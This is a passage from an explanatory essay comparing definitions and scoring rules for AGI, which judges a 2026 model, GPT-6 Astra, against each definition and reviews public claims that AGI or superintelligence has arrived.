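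One alternative is a weakest-link rule, under which the lowest-scoring domain determines the result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels of this kind, which an AI reaches only by passing a separate threshold for every family of abilities. A weakest-link rule suits a yes-or-no verdict but tracks progress poorly, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite the large difference between them.

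Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, a generalised mean is:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores matter more. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Three invented systems show the effect:

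| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine domains, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 60% in all ten domains | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

These figures penalise a missing ability, but they are very sensitive to scores near zero. In the table, raising memory storage from 0% to 10% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 79%, although the system still remembers very little. To keep a single zero from reducing the whole mean to zero, Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. If a zero counted as 1%, the result would be about 39%. The combined figure of 24% therefore depends partly on a number chosen for convenience.

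Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale. The two scores would also be far apart for a model that scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but could not store memories, since it would get less than 40% on Fourati's measure even with full marks in the other nine domains.

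Under all these rules, a system with full marks in every domain scores 100%. For systems that fall short, the choice of rule affects how far away AGI appears, and so affects claims such as the one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that GPT-5 is roughly halfway there. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His threshold limits how much a strength can make up for a weakness, because a system with half marks or less in any domain could not score above 95%.

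Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps. Visual reasoning, for example, was improving fast: on part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. But they think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when someone makes that breakthrough, and there is no trend to extrapolate because both models scored zero on memory storage.

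### Using human tests on machines

Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who does well on a short reasoning test will probably score above average on other tests too. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A good result on one test is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for machines, meaning that they may not measure the same ability as in people. They wanted researchers to check this before using the tests.

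Khoja and Hiscott report a case where the problem seems real. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, people find the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. Leading models did worse than most people when shown the pictures. When given the same problems in words, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, which put them above most people. The picture version apparently tested their vision more than their reasoning. Similarly, an engineer found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles after he enlarged them without changing their logic.

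Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They chose tests of narrow abilities because a machine may pass a broad test by using one ability to make up for the lack of another. To detect models that have memorised answers, they recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. Because they chose tasks over datasets, graders can switch to better tests as these appear.

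This is a reasonable case for starting with human abilities, but it does not show that each test isolates the same ability in a machine. When a model fails a test, the cause may not matter much to the conclusion. If an educated adult can solve a puzzle from a picture and the model can't, the model has not matched the adult. Developers trying to fix the failure need to know the cause, or they may work on reasoning when the problem is visual perception. A passed test is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much it shows about tasks outside the test.

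Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% stands for a "well-educated adult" who has mastered every domain, which a college degree does not guarantee. A system might therefore match a typical graduate and still score well below 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem, and many graduates could not answer all three.

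*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with setting a precise standard and drawing on a century of test design, but finds it unclear whether answering when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could score 100% without ever completing a project on its own, and would then fail the OpenAI charter's requirement of autonomy.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

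In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell, Morris, Legg and colleagues. They thought earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked sound comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or text, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions people use to plan and control their behaviour. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but would measure it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, so faster chips could raise a model's AGI score.

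Testers would first give the system private tasks that target each ability, checked by an independent party. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each ability. The profile does not combine these results into an overall score, because a strength in one ability could then hide a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in even one ability to struggle with some real-world tasks.

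The human standard differs from the one in the 2023 levels, which would compare a system doing law or accounting with lawyers or accountants. A system could therefore beat the median adult in all ten abilities and still fall short of Competent in either field. Burnell and colleagues also consider a much higher bar, the 99th percentile in every ability, but that too refers to adults in general.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. The same model could then get different results in different software, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. They compare including the tools to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

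The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are of hypothetical systems. The researchers judged existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, it also launched a public contest to build new tests. Forecasters could use "above the human median in all ten abilities" as an event once those tests and the human results exist, but that would not be a forecast about jobs. To predict economic effects, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on the work itself.

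## One system judged by every definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. Whether they were right depends on how they defined AGI.

Astra is no longer the strongest model. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Astra makes the better test case because ARC Prize has studied it in detail and researchers have had longer to argue about it. The benchmark scores for November's releases in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) come from the companies that made the models.

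### Astra at work

Most definitions in forecasting concern work, and the closest evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business workflows. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, and by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so the results can't show directly whether Astra matches an office worker, though an employer would probably not keep a worker with a similar record.

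Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* argues that independent results contradict OpenAI's, because Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's launch page reports similar results, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. Live Science adds that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That ranking compares models with one another, not with people, so it has little bearing on any definition of AGI.

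Live Science also reports that Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% at launch. ARC Prize published both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. OpenAI's policy is to report the best score at any setting, which makes the model look slightly better than it would to a customer who had to pick one setting in advance.

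The evidence is plainer for physical work. In November, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Even office jobs involve more than a computer can do. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a blog post on the newer Anthropic model, notes that "using a computer" is one task among many in most jobs, and finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many computer tasks.

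In the table, "disputed" means that a fair judge could decide either way, depending on how they read the clause.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Deciding clause and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Not met | "Most human professions". Most jobs include tasks away from a computer. |
| High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Not met | "Every task" and "all occupations". Machines cannot yet drive in all conditions. |
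| Transformative AI (Karnofsky's short definition) | Not testable | "Precipitates a transition". The effects could take decades to appear. |
| Transformative AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Not met | World output above 115% of its earlier peak. It has never grown nearly that fast. |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | Not met | "All of the human activities" that speed up science. OpenAI's target for a fully autonomous AI researcher is March 2028. |
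| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Not testable | A company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Only the company knows. |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Not tested | A Turing test with informed judges, among other tests. |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Not tested | Assembling a model car, among other tests. |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | Not met | Better than nine in ten professionals in "every" mainly non-physical occupation. Even Fable 5.2 falls behind people in places. |
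| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Disputed | "Most economically valuable work". OpenAI never said how to measure "most". |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not testable | The scale has no threshold, and nobody can calculate a score. |
| AGI (ARC Prize) | Not met | "Any skill a human can" acquire. This includes physical skills such as nursing. |
| Intelligence (Wang) | Disputed | "Adaptation". Astra works out unfamiliar games as it plays, but playing does not change the model. |
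| Level 1, "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023. |
| Level 2, "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Disputed | The median skilled adult at "most" tasks. Nobody has fixed the list of tasks. |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | Full marks for storing long-term memories. Astra relies on written notes. |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Not met | "Virtually all domains of interest". Fable 5.2's weaknesses count here too. |

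Astra clearly meets only the lowest standard in the table. Whether it meets the OpenAI charter's definition is harder to judge. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits that definition into two requirements, broad ability and autonomy, and judges that Astra comes closer to meeting the autonomy requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. But Astra would also have to outperform people at most valuable work. It fails if that includes physical work, and the AutomationBench score makes success doubtful even if only desk work counts.

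How Astra is judged on memory depends on what counts as part of the system. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes in Codex, its coding software, when it runs out of room for a long task, and search earlier parts of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such aids as workarounds for a missing ability. Google DeepMind's researchers would test a system together with its built-in tools, so the notes could raise Astra's result under their method.

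Cost could also count against Astra, because the Forecasting Research Institute sets a limit of five times the cost of human labour. At its best setting on ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost about $342 a game, roughly 27 times what ARC Prize paid human players before bonuses. A machine that beat professionals at a similar multiple of their cost would exceed the limit, though puzzle games are not an occupation and AI prices tend to fall.

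### Claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A few days later he was vaguer, posting that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Business Today, 2026).

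OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant piece of marketing, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Brockman did not try to show that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further on 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition to check his claim against. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Brockman didn't specify a definition or a test either.

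Marcus called Huang's statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His own standard is a list of ten varied tasks that he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus estimates that Astra manages one or two. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) cautions that the list is only a proposal, and the count comes from Marcus himself. But other people can repeat his count because the tasks are listed, which they can't do with Huang's claim.

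Others think AGI came much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. On this view Astra is certainly an AGI, but that doesn't mean it does any particular job well.

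Two researchers who helped establish the field of AGI disagree with him. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint would not count against Astra under Müller and Bostrom's definition, because a machine meets their standard for a profession if it does the work as well as a professional does.

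The consulting firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses a much lower standard. It describes four stages and says AI has reached the first, in which a system works effectively in one specific domain under close supervision. Such a system would not qualify under the charter's definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems." AI could have reached Forrester's first stage even if Marcus is right that Astra is not general.

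By November the argument had spread to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk said that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, without saying which model he meant. LeCun replied with his point about self-driving cars, and added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

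Neither man's evidence fits Bostrom's definition well. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an achievement in one domain, and Bostrom requires superiority in virtually all of them. LeCun's driving example tests perception and control of a car as well as intellect. His figure of 20 hours fits Chollet's definition better, because it describes how little practice people need to learn to drive.

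### Disagreements that a shared definition would leave

The two sides would still disagree about how good Astra is even if everyone agreed to use the definition in One Useful Thing, an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. That definition excludes physical work, so self-driving cars would no longer matter. It also doesn't require consciousness, and it requires creativity only where a task needs it.

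In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is impressed by the model and accepts that it is probably a real advance. He thinks the most important unknown is how robust its abilities are. He expects it to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. More of the usual benchmarks would not settle this, because most of them consist of problems with checkable answers. Trials in ordinary workplaces that compare the model with professionals doing the same work would be much better evidence.

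The blog tried something closer to this when its author asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells sales representatives which local building projects are coming. It produced the first issues by reading public agendas from 201 local governments. The blog calls the model "almost" AGI, but this was one person's judgement of tasks he chose himself, and a business plan does not show that customers will pay.

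People could also disagree about which achievements to credit to Astra. Around the time of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so someone applying it could count both models together. Under a definition that requires a single system, like those on Metaculus, Astra would get credit only for its own part.

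Sceptics' predictions can fail too. ARC Prize expected that AI might solve its games but would still need more moves than people. Six months after the test came out, Astra needed fewer moves than people on nearly every level. Anyone who denies that AGI has arrived because machines cannot do a particular thing may soon need a new reason, unless their definition fixes the requirement in advance.

### Which definitions imply which

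If meeting definition A guarantees meeting definition B, a consistent forecaster must consider B at least as likely as A to be met by any given year. If neither definition guarantees the other, either could be met first.

**HLMI in the AI Impacts sense implies Müller and Bostrom's HLMI.** If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do the work of a doctor, accountant or builder at least as well as a typical human in that job. AI Impacts makes an exception for tasks where being human is itself an advantage, which might exclude a few professions, such as the priesthood, but Müller and Bostrom require only "most" professions. If their wording means that a single machine must do all this work, machines could also do the task of connecting separate machines into one.

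Any machine that meets the AI Impacts definition also meets Müller and Bostrom's, so a researcher who gives the first an even chance of being met by 2042 should give the second at least an even chance. The reverse does not hold, because a machine that matched the typical worker in most professions at ten times the price would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not AI Impacts'.

**HLMI does not imply transformative AI.** A company could build machines that can do every task, decide they are too dangerous to release, and lock them away. HLMI would then exist, because machines could do the work, but society would not have changed. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it restricted Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a few trusted testers. HLMI does imply Karnofsky's longer definition, which an AI can meet just by being able to do most jobs at roughly human cost.

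**Transformative AI does not have to be general.** Suppose a program can only design materials, and one of its designs makes electricity so cheap that farming, transport and manufacturing all change as much as they did in the industrial revolution. The program would count as transformative AI because it caused that change, even though it could not pass a school exam or do most jobs.

**An agent can have a high universal-intelligence score without meeting any of the other definitions.** If the agent with the highest possible score were changed so that it stopped acting whenever its observations looked like a human workplace, it could not do any job and would transform nothing. Its score would still hardly fall, because only long programs can generate anything as detailed as an office or a hospital, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives such environments almost no weight on any ordinary reference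 machine.

### Proposals for clearer terms

The confusion extends well beyond the definitions in the table. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. It sorts the terms into four groups, for terms that describe an AI system's form, how developers might build it, its effects on society (which includes "transformative AI") or the dangerous capabilities it might have.

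Maas does not recommend a single best definition, because people define AI for different purposes. Researchers who want to build it need a goal, researchers who study its impact need to describe its effects, and regulators need to say which systems a law covers. He thinks definitions based on effects or capabilities usually serve regulators better than technical ones.

A poorly chosen definition can weaken a law. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective. Courts also often read legal terms in their ordinary sense. If a law referred to "transformative AI" without defining it, a judge might apply it to far smaller changes than Karnofsky meant.

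Sarma and colleagues found that better definitions would end only some of the arguments over dates. They advise governments to spend less effort predicting when AGI will arrive and to prepare for several possible futures. They also suggest agreeing in advance on observable signs that would lead planners to reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

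Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would stop using the term "AGI" for forecasts. She compares it to a cloud. From a distance, people could point at it and understand one another, because all the definitions lay in roughly the same direction. Today's AI is inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Its abilities are so uneven that the dates when it meets each definition could be far apart. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a child to that of a graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time.

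Toner recommends naming the specific change that matters and explaining why. Under her approach, someone worried about runaway progress would talk about fully automated AI research, someone worried about permanent unemployment about AI as adaptable as a person, and someone worried about losing control about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Forecasters could then disagree about one event at a time. But these milestones need definitions too. "As adaptable as humans" raises all of Chollet's questions about how to measure learning, and PASTA shows that even "automated research" leaves open how much faster the research must go.

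She still accepts "superintelligence" as a rough name for AI far beyond today's, because she thinks such AI is far enough away. One of her readers replied that people were already defining that word in misleading ways too. Musk's announcement in November supports the reader's point. If prominent people use "superintelligence" for existing models, the word will soon be as confusing as "AGI".

Some researchers object to AGI as a goal as well as a term. Goldfeder and colleagues regard people as specialists and would rather build specialised systems that adapt quickly and exceed human performance. Goertzel agrees that the human level is "an arbitrary point", because nothing suggests that people are the limit of intelligence.

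But he also explains why researchers wanted a shared goal. In the 1990s, when funding and interest in AI were low, anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed, in his words, "a nutcase". Goertzel and others thought the field needed to be ambitious again, and a vague goal can bring people together to do that. A vague goal is less useful to a company with billions of dollars to spend, which has to choose between, say, robots, automated research and better memory, because all three could count as progress towards AGI.
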